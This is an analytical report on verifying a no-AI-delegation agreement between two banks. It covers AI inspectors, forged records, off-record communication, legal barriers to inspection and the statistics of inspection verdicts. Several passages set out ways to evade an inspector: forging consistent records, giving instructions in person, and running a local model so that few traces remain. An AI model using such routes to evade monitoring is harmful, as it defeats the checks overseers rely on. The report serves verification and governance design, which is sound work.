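Forethought suggests measuring how often its proposed prototype can tell a real environment from a counterfeit one, but reports no results. The experiment could give an inspector 100 sets of company records, half real and half from a program like Flynt's. The inspector would get about 50 right by guessing, so it would need at least 59 right for luck to be an unlikely explanation.

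Real records are hard to find. The best-known collection has about 500,000 emails from 150 Enron employees, but it is more than 20 years old, comes from a company that collapsed in a fraud, and contains only email. It is also public, so a model might recognise it from its training data instead of working out that it is real. The banks could use their own archives, which no model should have seen.

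A completely invented company is also too easy a test. Most of Bank A's records would be genuine even if it cheated, so the inspector would need to find a few thousand forged reasons among millions of real documents. A second team should improve the forgeries after each round, since defences that work against fixed attacks often fail against attackers who adapt.

### How large a forgery would have to be

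Guha and colleagues conclude that abuse of discovery software is "possible but preventable". Many attacks only partly succeed because the other side finds the hidden material through further searches or depositions. The threat of penalties also deters deliberate tampering. A confidential inspection of two rival banks lacks most of these protections. Guha and colleagues also point out that the party producing the documents knows far more about them than its opponent, so mistakes tend to favour the producing party.

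The economics are less favourable to a forger. Delegating all 100,000 loans saves Bank A $20 million, or $200 each, so forging the records of 500 loans would save it only $100,000. To save millions, it would have to forge tens of thousands of files a year and keep them consistent with genuine records and with any records outsiders hold. A bank that planned this from the start and generated its internal records from a single log might well succeed, and nobody has shown that an AI inspector could catch it.

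However, even if AI wrote the officers' reasons for them, the officers would know whether they had read the files that carry their names. If each of 175 officers had an independent 1 per cent chance of telling someone outside the bank in a given year, there would be about an 83 per cent chance that at least one did. Officers may be less likely to talk if they fear for their jobs or see colleagues stay silent. If only 20 officers signed everything, the same calculation would give 18 per cent, but the missing staff would then show up in the payroll.

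## What if the decisions never reach the record?

Bank A wouldn't have to forge anything if its incriminating conversations left no record. A branch manager who wants officers to approve whatever the model recommends can tell them in person. Staff at an honest bank may also write less once they know an inspector reads their messages, because a joke or a passing doubt could look like evidence of hidden delegation.

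### A committee discovers its transcripts

Some of the best evidence on how people react to scrutiny comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. From the 1970s, its staff taped meetings to help write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were later erased. In October 1993, when the committee was under pressure from Congress, most members learned that staff had kept typed transcripts. The committee soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later did the same for new ones. Researchers can therefore compare what the same people said when they thought they were speaking privately with what they said when they expected the public to read it.

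Alan Greenspan, the FOMC's chairman, told Congress in 1993 that he feared publication would turn the committee's record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements", as quoted by Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested the similar idea that members who worry about their careers will disagree less if outsiders can read the debate, and found evidence that publication did discourage dissent. Their 2004 working paper of the same title reports the effect for opinions on both the current interest rate and the committee's "bias", its signal about future policy.

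*Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) uses Meade's data to compare the four years before the change with the four years after it. The figures below cover voting members only. Governors work at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington, and the other members are presidents of regional banks.

| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 32 | 32 |
| Times a member disagreed aloud with the chairman's proposal | 48 | 27 |
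| – governors | 17 | 5 |
| – regional presidents | 31 | 22 |
| Votes against the proposal | 35 | 13 |

Swank and colleagues think part of the debate moved out of the recorded meetings. In their model, experts want to look competent, and competent people tend to reach the same view, so open disagreement damages everyone's reputation. If outsiders can read the debate, members hold it in private beforehand and then present a united front. Greenspan had predicted "one-on-one pre-meeting discussions". Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, wrote that Greenspan visited the governors before meetings, and later used a Monday board meeting for a real exchange of views. The regional presidents did not take part. This fits the table, where spoken dissent fell by 71 per cent among governors and 29 per cent among presidents.

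But Meyer arrived after the change, so his account can't show that the private talks began because of it. Dissent might also have fallen because interest rate decisions became easier. Swank and colleagues doubt this, partly because the committee changed rates ten times in the later period and only five times in the earlier one.

Hansen and colleagues found that publication had benefits too. They studied the 19 members serving when the news came out, using word counts and software that sorts speech into topics. Each meeting had a round on the economy, for which members prepared, and a more spontaneous round on policy. In the policy round, members asked 29 per cent fewer questions and made 16 per cent fewer statements after the change. But they spoke 30 per cent more words and cited 45 per cent more numbers, which suggests longer, scripted speeches.

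Some of this could have other causes. Staff began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which may have removed short interruptions, and the economy had changed. So Hansen and colleagues also compared newer members, who had more reputation to gain or lose, with veterans at the same meetings. Relative to veterans, newer members began citing more numbers and covering a wider range of topics in the economic round. In the policy round, they asked fewer questions and became less likely to disagree with Greenspan.

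After the change, members, including Greenspan, were also more likely to later discuss topics that newer colleagues had raised. Hansen and colleagues conclude that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity. This evidence is indirect, because a topic can spread without improving the decision, and the transcripts omit what members said to each other before the meeting.

At Bank A, inspection might make officers read loan files more carefully. It might also stop them from asking each other, "Does anyone understand why the model rejected this one?" That would deprive the bank of a useful question and the inspector of a sign that officers were thinking for themselves. The effect could be weaker than at the Federal Reserve, since officers' words would reach only an inspector, not the public.

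### Private phones and vanishing chats

American securities firms must keep their staff's business messages so that regulators can read them. From fiscal year 2022, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought 95 cases over messages that firms failed to keep because staff sent them outside official channels. Penalties totaled $2.3 billion, according to the SEC statement in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). In the August 2024 cases against 26 firms, supervisors and senior managers also broke the rules, according to FX News Group's *SEC fines 26 broker-dealers and investment advisers more than $390M*. Some employees had set their devices to delete messages automatically, according to the compliance consultancy IQ-EQ's *Roundup*.

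The firms' offence was failing to keep the messages, whatever they contained. Orrick (2026), a law firm, reports that the SEC under its present leadership calls the cases a "misallocation of Commission resources" that identified no direct harm to investors. Even so, the SEC has refused several firms' requests to soften their earlier settlements, according to Holland & Knight (2025).

Many of Google's internal chats disappeared after 24 hours unless an employee turned on the chat history, and Google left that choice to staff even when it had a legal duty to preserve evidence. In *Epic Games v Google*, a case about Google's app store, Judge James Donato found in 2023 that the company had intended to keep the chats out of the lawsuit. He told jurors they could infer that the missing messages would have hurt Google, and they found for Epic. The jury also had a great deal of other evidence, so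 nobody can say how much the missing chats contributed to the verdict.

In the Justice Department's internet search case, Judge Mehta declined to punish Google for the same practice. He had already found against the company on other evidence, but he warned that it might not escape punishment next time. Another judge ruled against Google in the department's advertising case in 2025, also without presuming anything about the lost chats. Both judges could rule without the chats because lawyers had collected millions of other documents and questioned witnesses, whereas Bank B would have only the inspector's verdict.

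Freedom-of-information laws may have a similar effect on officials, but the evidence is inconclusive. Tony Blair, whose government passed Britain's law, later complained that it made people careful about what they put in writing. A 2010 study of the law's effects on central government, by Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover of University College London, found little evidence that officials were writing less because of it. A parliamentary committee reviewed the question in 2012 and could not reach a firm conclusion. Nobody can count the memos that officials decided not to write, so researchers have to rely heavily on what officials tell them.

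### A model has to receive the files

Two people can agree on a loan in an unrecorded conversation, but a model that decides 100,000 loans a year has to receive the files and return its answers. If each file contains 100,000 words, or roughly 130,000 tokens, the model would read 13 billion tokens a year. If Bank A used an outside supplier, the supplier would normally log the requests and send a bill, and both would leave traces in Bank A's network and accounts.

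The bill could be easy to miss among a large bank's other software costs, though, because reading all the files would cost $26,000 at $2 per million tokens. Bank A could also run an open-weight model on a machine in its own office. A computer that processes 5,000 tokens a second would read a year's files in about 30 days, so an inspector that looked for a jump in electricity use would probably find nothing.

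The loan system is a better place to look. Some person or program has to open about 400 applications every working day, and about 400 answers have to reach the officers. If a program opens the files, the access log should show an account reading far faster than a person could. If officers copy the files to another machine, the log should show hundreds of exports. Bank A runs this system and could switch off or edit its logs, so the nightly commitments would have to cover them.

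Bank A could keep an AI's decisions out of its records, but the lack of human work is harder to hide. A payroll with too few loan officers would reveal the delegation even if the inspector never found the model.

### Where few traces remain

This reasoning is weaker when one person uses an AI on their own. An officer could photograph a two-page loan summary with her phone and ask a chatbot what to do. The bank's systems would show only an ordinary approval a few minutes later. Her managers might not know she had done this, so the contract would have to state whether Bank A is responsible for staff who secretly delegate their own work to an AI.

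Bank A could also hire a consultancy to write opinions on borrowers, and the consultancy could have an AI write them under an analyst's name. The inspector would see the contract, the invoices and the opinions, but not the consultancy's logs. The price might still reveal this. If an analyst costs $60 an hour, a fee of $10 per opinion pays for only ten minutes of work. The banks could agree to use only contractors that accept the same inspection, which would probably raise prices and rule out some good firms.

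A few important decisions would be much harder to check than 100,000 routine ones. Suppose the agreement also requires a person to decide whether the bank stops lending to a whole industry. Bank A's chief executive could describe the choice to an AI on her own phone, then present its answer to the board as hers. The minutes would accurately describe a discussion among people. No loan files would move, and nobody would notice missing hours.

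The inspector would also have fewer chances to catch her. If its chance of detection per decision were 1 per cent, as in the loan example, it would have only about a 5 per cent chance of finding any of five hidden delegations. The banks could hold such meetings in a room without phones and have the board question her closely about her reasons, but neither would help much if she had prepared well with the AI. Rival defence ministries might care mostly about decisions of this kind, so an inspector that worked for bank loans could be of little use to them.

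### Requiring a record

The banks could make record-keeping part of the rule. New Zealand's *Public Records Act 2005* requires public offices to create full and accurate records of their affairs, and American federal officials who send work messages from a personal account must copy them to an official one within 20 days. EU rules go further and require investment firms to record telephone calls about clients' orders and write notes of relevant face-to-face conversations with clients.

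Bank A's loan officer might have to write down her reasons for each loan on the day she decides it. If that takes five minutes a loan, it adds about 8,300 hours a year, or five full-time staff. Recording every conversation about a loan would cost more and could discourage officers from asking questions they ought to ask. The Federal Reserve evidence supports recording decisions and the reasons for them, but not casual discussion. Inspectors would then miss some AI advice because it went unrecorded.

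A duty to record also needs a consequence when the record is missing. Lawyers call it an adverse inference when a court assumes that missing evidence would have hurt the party that lost it. In American federal courts, Rule 37(e) limits this for electronic records:

1. The party should have kept the information for a lawsuit and lost it because it did not take reasonable steps.
2. Nobody can restore the information or replace it from another source.
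3. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm.
4. Only if the party intended to deprive the other side of the information may the judge presume that it was unfavourable, tell the jury to do so, or decide the case on that basis.

The rule therefore does not allow an adverse inference for carelessness alone. An inspector that applied the same rule would have to judge whether Bank A deleted a chat channel on purpose, and AI readers have so far been poor judges of motive. The rule also covers only information that once existed in electronic form, so it would not cover instructions that a manager gave in person.

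A missing record is stronger evidence of cheating if honest banks rarely lose theirs. Suppose Bank B thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Bank A is cheating, then finds that a month of chat messages is missing. If half of cheating banks would lose such messages but only 5 per cent of honest ones would, the chance that Bank A is cheating rises to about 71 per cent. If 30 per cent of honest banks would lose them, it rises only to 29 per cent. The SEC's cases suggest that 30 per cent may be closer than 5 per cent for messages, because staff at many firms used private channels and some of them probably did so only for convenience. A bank has little excuse for losing a loan file, however, because it needs the file to collect its money.

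The strictest remedy would treat any loan without a complete record as a breach, regardless of motive. The penalty for a missing file would have to be at least as high as the penalty for a delegated loan, or a bank that had cheated would do better to delete the evidence. But if the penalty were $1,000 a file, an honest bank that accidentally lost 0.5 per cent of its files, or 500 a year, would pay $500,000 a year. The banks could allow 500 missing files a year before any penalty applied. A dishonest bank could then delegate 500 loans and delete the records without being punished, but at $200 a loan it would save only $100,000.

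They could also reduce the penalty for a bank that reports its own gaps. When the SEC set fines for missing messages, an official said that self-reporting was the most significant factor, ahead of others such as cooperation and efforts to comply, according to Carlton Fields' *SEC Penalties for Off-Channel Communications*. Twelve firms settled in January 2025, White & Case's *SEC Announces Possible Last Wave of Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Actions* (2025) reports. Most paid between $4 million and $12 million, but one that had reported itself paid $600,000, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Sweep Continues* (2025). A similar discount would give Bank A a reason to look for business messages on its officers' phones, though privacy law may limit the search.

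## What laws stand in the way of reading staff messages and privileged files?

Bank A can sign a contract that opens its records to an inspector, but others may have a say over those records too. Employees wrote the messages, lawyers gave advice in confidence, and some governments restrict which records may leave the country. A competition authority might also object to the agreement the inspector is meant to enforce.

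### Staff messages

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 makes it illegal to access stored electronic messages without authorisation. It exempts access authorised by the provider of the message service, which can be a company that runs its own mail system. A federal appeals court applied this exemption in *Fraser v Nationwide* (2003), after an insurance company searched an agent's email on the company's server. Bank A can therefore let an inspector read the mail on the bank's systems. A separate law on intercepting messages in transit generally requires the consent of one party to the conversation, and some states require everyone's consent. The inspector should therefore read only stored messages, and Bank A should give its staff written notice.

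The exemption doesn't cover personal accounts. In *Pure Power Boot Camp v Warrior Fitness Boot Camp* (2008), a federal court in New York found that a gym owner had broken the Act by using a password saved on a company computer to read a former employee's private email. Bank A would need an officer's permission to search the officer's personal accounts for business messages.

European law is stricter. Under the GDPR, "processing" includes automated operations, so an AI reading messages counts even if no person sees them. Bank A would need a legal basis for this. Consent is a weak one, because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. The more likely basis is "legitimate interests", which requires that the reading be necessary and that the employees' interests don't outweigh the bank's. If login times and payroll data could establish whether officers decide the loans,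 Bank A would struggle to show that reading everyone's mail was necessary. Messages about health or trade union membership need a further, narrower justification.

The leading human rights case is *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017). A Romanian company had a sales engineer open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers, then recorded his messages for about a week. It confronted him with 45 pages of transcript, including intimate messages to his fiancée and his brother, and dismissed him for using the account privately. The European Court of Human Rights held that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy, because an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". The Court said national courts should consider whether the employer gave advance notice, how much it read, whether it had good reasons, whether a less intrusive method would have worked,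 what consequences the employee faced, and what safeguards existed.

An inspector that read all of Bank A's messages from the start would do badly on several of these points. The bank would have a better case if the inspector began with approval logs, opened messages only for sampled or suspicious loans, skipped folders marked private, and never named an officer in its verdict. But each limit gives a dishonest bank somewhere to hide things, and telling staff about the inspector may lead them to put less in writing.

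In Germany, if Bank A has a works council, which employees elect to represent them, it would also need to negotiate with that council. The council has a right of co-determination over technical systems designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, including an inspector that measures how long officers spend on each file. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. Bank A therefore can't promise Bank B a firm starting date. The works council also can't waive the GDPR's protections, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in December 2024.

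### Advice from lawyers

Suppose Bank A's lawyers sent its managers a memo warning that officers were approving whatever the model recommended. The memo may be the bank's most useful document for an inspector, but in the United States attorney-client privilege protects it. If the bank voluntarily shows the memo to an outsider, it usually waives the privilege, and a borrower who sues the bank could then demand the memo too.

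Companies have tried to show privileged files to one recipient while still withholding them from others, which lawyers call selective waiver. A federal appeals court allowed this in *Diversified Industries v Meredith* (1978). Diversified had given the Securities and Exchange Commission its lawyers' report on suspected bribery, and the court held that it could still withhold the report from a company that was suing it. Nearly every other federal appeals court to consider selective waiver has rejected it. In *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), a lawyer in a dispute over the rights to Superman had given documents to federal prosecutors, who promised to keep them confidential. The court held that his opponent, DC Comics, could still obtain them.

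Federal Rule of Evidence 502 partly solves this problem. A federal judge can order that disclosing privileged files in connection with a lawsuit before the court does not waive privilege, and the order holds in every other federal and state case. Without such an order, an agreement about waiver binds only those who signed it. The banks could use the rule if their inspection were part of a court settlement, but no judge could issue the order if the inspection rested on a private contract alone.

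Since 2006, federal law has let banks give privileged files to their supervisors without losing the privilege against anyone else. Congress could extend the same protection to accredited inspectors.

### Is an AI an outsider?

American judges disagreed in 2026 about whether an AI is legally like a filing cabinet, in which case letting it read a privileged memo would disclose nothing. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) considered about 31 documents recording an executive's exchanges with Anthropic's AI model Claude. Heppner, who faced fraud charges, had used Claude on his own initiative to work out a defence, and had typed in things his lawyers had told him.

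Rakoff held that privilege did not cover the exchanges, because Claude isn't a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on users' inputs and pass them to third parties, including regulators. He also found that Heppner had waived any privilege in his lawyers' information by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic, as he would have by sharing it with any other third party. But Rakoff added that if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent.

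In the same month, a magistrate judge in Michigan let a self-represented woman withhold her exchanges with AI tools. He wrote that generative AI programs "are tools, not persons", as quoted in Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes on Whether AI-Generated Materials Warrant Work Product*. In June, a Texas judge also found no waiver after privately reviewing a company's ChatGPT conversations, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). A day later, a New York judge blocked a demand for a litigant's entire ChatGPT account, the law firm Jones Walker reports.

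The Michigan, Texas and New York rulings help the banks less than they seem to, because they concern work product, which is material prepared for a lawsuit. JD Supra's *Still in the Blast Zone* explains that disclosure to any third party can waive attorney-client privilege, whereas many courts hold that only disclosure to an adversary, or in a way likely to reach one, waives work-product protection. The lawyers' March memo was ordinary advice, so only attorney-client privilege protects it.

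The banks could avoid some of the facts that counted against privilege in *Heppner* by banning training on the files in their contract and using secure hardware to stop the operator from reading them. The National Law Review points out that the ruling rested on the consumer privacy terms and the lack of direction from a lawyer, and that a company using business AI with its own lawyers might get a different result. But the inspector would also be answering a rival's questions, so a judge might see it as Bank B's agent, even if it could send Bank B only one of three words. It would also be hard to describe the inspector as an assistant to Bank A's lawyers, because its job is to check on the bank rather than help them advise it.

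For now, the safest course is to keep privileged files away from the inspector. Privilege protects what Bank A and its lawyers told each other but not the underlying facts, so the inspector could still read the approval logs. Bank A might abuse privilege by copying a lawyer into every awkward email. To discourage that, the bank could hire an independent outside lawyer to check a random sample of the withheld messages. If she found no improper claims among 300, she could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 1 per cent. The inspector would still miss the March memo, because the bank would be entitled to withhold it.

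Privilege is narrower when the European Commission investigates breaches of EU competition law. In *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2010), the Court of Justice held that it does not cover a company's exchanges with its in-house lawyers in these investigations. The Commission had taken two such emails during a search of Akzo's offices in England. If the Commission investigated the banks' agreement, it could read what their in-house lawyers had written about the agreement.

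### Inspections that a government compels

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, so it does not restrain a private inspector whom Bank A invites in. It would apply if a statute or treaty made the inspections compulsory.

In *Marshall v Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical business turned away a federal safety inspector who had no warrant. The Supreme Court ruled for the owner, but held that officials could get a warrant without evidence of a violation, for example by showing that they had picked the business under a general and neutral plan. A government that chose banks at random for AI inspection could probably meet this standard.

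In a similar case, *Los Angeles v Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled against a city law that required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand. Owners who refused could be arrested on the spot, and the Court held that they must first have a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand. A bank could use that time to alter its files, but the nightly commitments would expose changes to older records. The Court recognises an exception for a few closely regulated industries, such as liquor and firearms. Government examiners already inspect banks, so banks might fall under this exception, but AI companies would have a stronger argument that they don't.

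The United States had to reconcile these rules with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets international inspectors visit private chemical plants. Under Senate conditions from 1997 and a 1998 law, the government first seeks the owner's consent. If the owner refuses a routine visit, officials need a *Barlow's*-type administrative warrant. For a challenge inspection, which another country requests because it suspects cheating, they need a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. Companies can claim compensation from the US government if an inspector leaks their trade secrets.

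A treaty on AI could copy this arrangement, but the criminal warrant would be a serious obstacle because a country that suspects hidden delegation may have no evidence of it until someone reads the files. The 1998 law also lets the President refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. If other countries claimed the same right, any of them could block the most important inspections.

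### Records that can't cross a border

If Bank A has a branch in Shanghai, Chinese law adds another obstacle. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, bars anyone from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. The article would apply if a foreign judge wanted the files to settle a disputed verdict, but not if Bank A shared them with Bank B. Other Chinese rules require a security assessment before "important data" can leave the country, and the state secrets law can apply to companies that hold government information. American rules in force since April 2025 similarly restrict deals that give Chinese-controlled companies access to large sets of Americans' financial data.

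A practical solution is to run a copy of the inspector in Shanghai, where the records are, and send only its verdict abroad. This greatly reduces what leaves China. An official might still treat a verdict based on restricted data as an export, so the banks should get approval first.

Auditing provides a precedent for getting approval, but it also shows that approval can take years. For more than a decade, Chinese restrictions kept the US audit regulator from fully inspecting accounting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. In 2020 Congress threatened to bar Chinese companies from American stock exchanges over the restrictions. The accounting firms could not have granted full access by contract, so it required an agreement between the two governments, which they reached in August 2022. More than 30 American inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong, and in December the regulator announced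 that it had obtained complete access for the first time.

The same problem would be worse for rival defence ministries, because showing classified files to an unauthorised person is a crime. An agreement between two officials would make the disclosure legal only if they had their governments' authority to allow it.

### The agreement may itself be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts judge most agreements between competitors under a "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harms. Courts condemn a few kinds outright, or "per se", including agreements to limit output.

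The two banks would argue that their rule limits how they decide loans, not how many they make. A borrower could answer that the rule keeps lending slow and expensive. The banks' own reasons for signing would help the borrower. When one bank delegates, the other loses $30 million a year, partly because customers leave, and winning customers from a slower rival is competition that the Act protects. The banks could point to the damage done when similar AI systems misjudge the same borrowers, but even that might not count as a defense.

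In *National Society of Professional Engineers v United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court, as quoted by Felstead, called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". He thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause in AI development, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls on outsiders. The case for special treatment would be much weaker for business loans.

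Using an inspector increases the legal risk. Felstead observes that the verification and penalties for cheating that make a pause work also help prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A plaintiff could produce the inspection contract as evidence. He considers separate contracts between each company and a shared auditor more defensible, although one company's audit result would still restrict another's output.

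A losing defendant pays triple damages. Suppose competition would have forced each bank to pass on half of its $20 million annual saving to borrowers. After three years the borrowers would have lost $60 million, so the award could reach $180 million, three times what the two banks together earned from the agreement.

European law carries similar risks. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The carmakers had agreed to hold back a technology rather than to fix prices, which makes the case uncomfortably close to what the banks propose.

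### What would make it legal

American officials have said companies can already cooperate on safety without an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, inviting AI companies to discuss their concerns. OpenAI also said it needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked for a narrow antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

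These assurances mostly concern sharing information about safety. The government's 2014 statement on cybersecurity, which Woodward alluded to, covers technical details of threats. According to Mondaq, the statement doesn't necessarily settle whether competitors may coordinate output or release dates. An agreement to limit automation is closer to that kind of coordination than to a warning about a virus. General guidelines on cooperation between competitors might have helped, but the agencies withdrew them in December 2024. They began consulting on a replacement in February 2026, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*.

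The banks could instead describe their plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue. Just Security objects that these letters often take months, which is too long for urgent AI research, but two banks could easily wait. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of a panel of antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption for AI safety agreements but thought guidance or review letters would be useful. One expert doubted that agencies are allowed to weigh safety benefits against harm to competition at all, given the *Professional Engineers* ruling. A favourable letter also wouldn't stop borrowers or state attorneys general from suing.

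Only legislation could do that. A bill before the U.S. Senate, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would let companies agree to delay or limit the "use" of AI, among other things, if they:

- act only to reduce listed security risks, with at most an insubstantial part of the action serving other purposes
- notify the Justice Department in writing beforehand
- can prove, if someone sues, that they acted in good faith and for that purpose.

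The listed risks include help with weapons of mass destruction, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and AI that substantially reduces people's ability to oversee or shut it down. AI developers might qualify if they agreed that people would decide which models to release. The banks almost certainly wouldn't, because they also want to protect their profits.

The bill's prospects are unclear. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Congress had not released the defence bill's final text as of early December.

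Legislators could also impose the rule. Felstead points out that if a statute required AI companies to stop at certain thresholds, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because obeying the law isn't a conspiracy. If banking law required a person to decide every large loan, the banks would only need to agree on how to check each other. They would still have to keep prices and customer names out of the verdict, as merging companies do with clean teams.

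### What the banks can settle themselves

A contract can waive only the rights of the people who sign it. The banks can agree to open their own mail systems to inspection, leave out privileged files and keep records in the country where those records are stored, but they can't bind a borrower, a works council or a foreign ministry.

| Obstacle | What a contract and notice to staff can settle | What needs someone else |
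|---|---|---|
| Staff messages | Stored work messages on the bank's own systems in the US | Staff permission for personal accounts; works council agreement or a conciliation ruling in Germany; the GDPR's limits apply regardless |
| Privileged files | Leaving them out, with an independent check | A court order or statute to let the inspector read them without waiver |
| Compelled inspection | Nothing, if the inspected party refuses | A statute with warrants and a chance to object; a treaty between states |
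| Restricted data | Running the inspector where the records are | Official approval, or an agreement between governments |
| Antitrust | A narrow rule that excludes prices and volumes | A review letter to reduce the risk; a statute to remove it |

Two American banks could probably start with written notice to their staff, a list of excluded files and a favourable review letter, though there would be some risk of borrowers suing. AI developers in the United States and China would need permission from both governments before an inspector could open any restricted files.

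## How much should the parties trust a verdict?

If the first verdict Bank B receives on Bank A is "not compliant", the chance that Bank A cheated depends on the inspector's error rates and on how common cheating is.

Take 1,000 banks with agreements like this one, 100 of which cheat. An inspector with a detection rate of 80 per cent and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent would flag 80 of the cheats and 45 of the 900 honest banks. So 80 of the 125 flagged banks are guilty, or 64 per cent. Of the 875 banks it clears, 20 cheated, or 2.3 per cent. In general, if a share p of banks cheat, the detection rate is d and the false alarm rate is f, then

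P(cheated | flagged) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

P(cheated | cleared) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

The false alarm rate is 5 per cent throughout the table. If document preparation cuts the detection rate to 30 per cent, the inspector catches only 30 cheats but still accuses 45 honest banks. A flagged bank is then more likely to be innocent than guilty.

| Share of banks that cheat | Flagged bank guilty (80% detection) | Cleared bank guilty (80% detection) | Flagged bank guilty (30% detection) | Cleared bank guilty (30% detection) |
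|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 0.2% | 6% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 64% | 2.3% | 40% | 7.6% |
| 50% | 94% | 17% | 86% | 42% |

A clean verdict from the weaker inspector lowers Bank B's suspicion only from 10 per cent to 7.6 per cent, which is hardly worth paying for. The table also shows why two reasonable people at Bank B could read the same verdict differently. Someone who initially thought that half of all banks cheat would still put the chance of guilt at 17 per cent after a clean verdict from the better inspector.

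All of these inputs are illustrative. A limited search found no measured detection or false alarm rates for an inspector of this kind.

*Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) tested a related task, in which an AI auditor had to trace a fault planted at one step in a simulated supply chain of AI agents. In one set of runs, when none of the agents' reports named the right step, the auditor found it in only 4.1 per cent of cases, although random guessing would have found it in 20 per cent. Given the raw documents from the same cases, it found the step 60.3 per cent of the time. Deleting the line in which each agent named its suspect raised accuracy to 45.2 per cent. But when the agents had suspected the right step, the same deletion lowered accuracy from 70.5 to 55.7 per cent.

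The auditor's false accusations also depended on what it read. It accused nobody in 7,996 fault-free cases in which every agent stayed silent. When an agent raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent party in 34.4 or 62.6 per cent of cases, depending on which model the agents used. Similarly, an inspector at Bank A might catch few delegated loans if every file lists an officer as the decision-maker, and make more false accusations if one resentful employee writes that her colleagues approve everything. Its detection rate may therefore vary between banks.

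### What finding nothing proves

Bank B may care less about whether Bank A ever broke the rule than about how often. Say the inspector draws 300 of Bank A's 100,000 loans at random, studies them all and finds no delegated decision. If the AI had decided a share q of all the loans, the chance of drawing 300 clean ones would be about

(1 − q)³⁰⁰

This falls to 5 per cent when q is about 1 per cent. Bank B can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the true share is no more than about 1 per cent. (Dividing three by the sample size gives roughly the same limit.) A share of 1 per cent would still mean about 1,000 delegated loans, which would save Bank A $200,000 a year. To bring the limit down to 100 loans, the inspector would have to study 3,000.

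"95 per cent confidence" here means that if the share were above 1 per cent, fewer than one sample in 20 would come out this clean. It doesn't mean that Bank A has a 95 per cent chance of being under the limit. That chance again depends on how suspicious Bank B was beforehand.

The calculation also assumes that the inspector recognises every delegated decision it reads, and the elusion test in lawsuits makes the same assumption about reviewers. If the inspector recognises only half of them, the bound doubles to 2 per cent, or 2,000 loans. If it recognises one in ten, the bound is 10 per cent. A kind of delegation that it never recognises could affect every loan at the bank without being detected in any sample.

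The contract would also need to allow for some false flags. If the inspector wrongly flags one human decision in 100, an honest bank will typically have three false flags in a sample of 300 decisions.

Random sampling is also a poor way to check a few very important decisions. If Bank B mainly cares about Bank A's five largest loans, a sample of 300 loans has about a 1.5 per cent chance of including any of them, so the inspector should read all five.

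### More years and more inspectors

A 30 per cent chance of catching a cheat each year sounds poor, but over three years it adds up to

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66 per cent

if the years are independent. They may not be. Perhaps half of all cheats use a method that the inspector catches 60 per cent of the time, and the other half use one that it never catches. The yearly rate is still 30 per cent, but after three years the inspector will have caught only 47 per cent of the cheats. In the worst case, it catches the same 30 per cent in the first year and nobody new after that. Drawing a fresh sample each year won't solve this if the inspector keeps misreading the same kind of file. Changing the inspector's model or its methods might.

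A longer series of inspections catches more cheats, but it also produces more false alarms, so an accusation is weaker evidence of guilt. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent a year, an honest bank has a 14 per cent chance of being accused at least once in three years. If one bank in ten cheats and each inspection detects 30 per cent of cheats, a bank flagged in a single inspection has a 40 per cent chance of being guilty, but a bank flagged at least once in three years has a 34 per cent chance.

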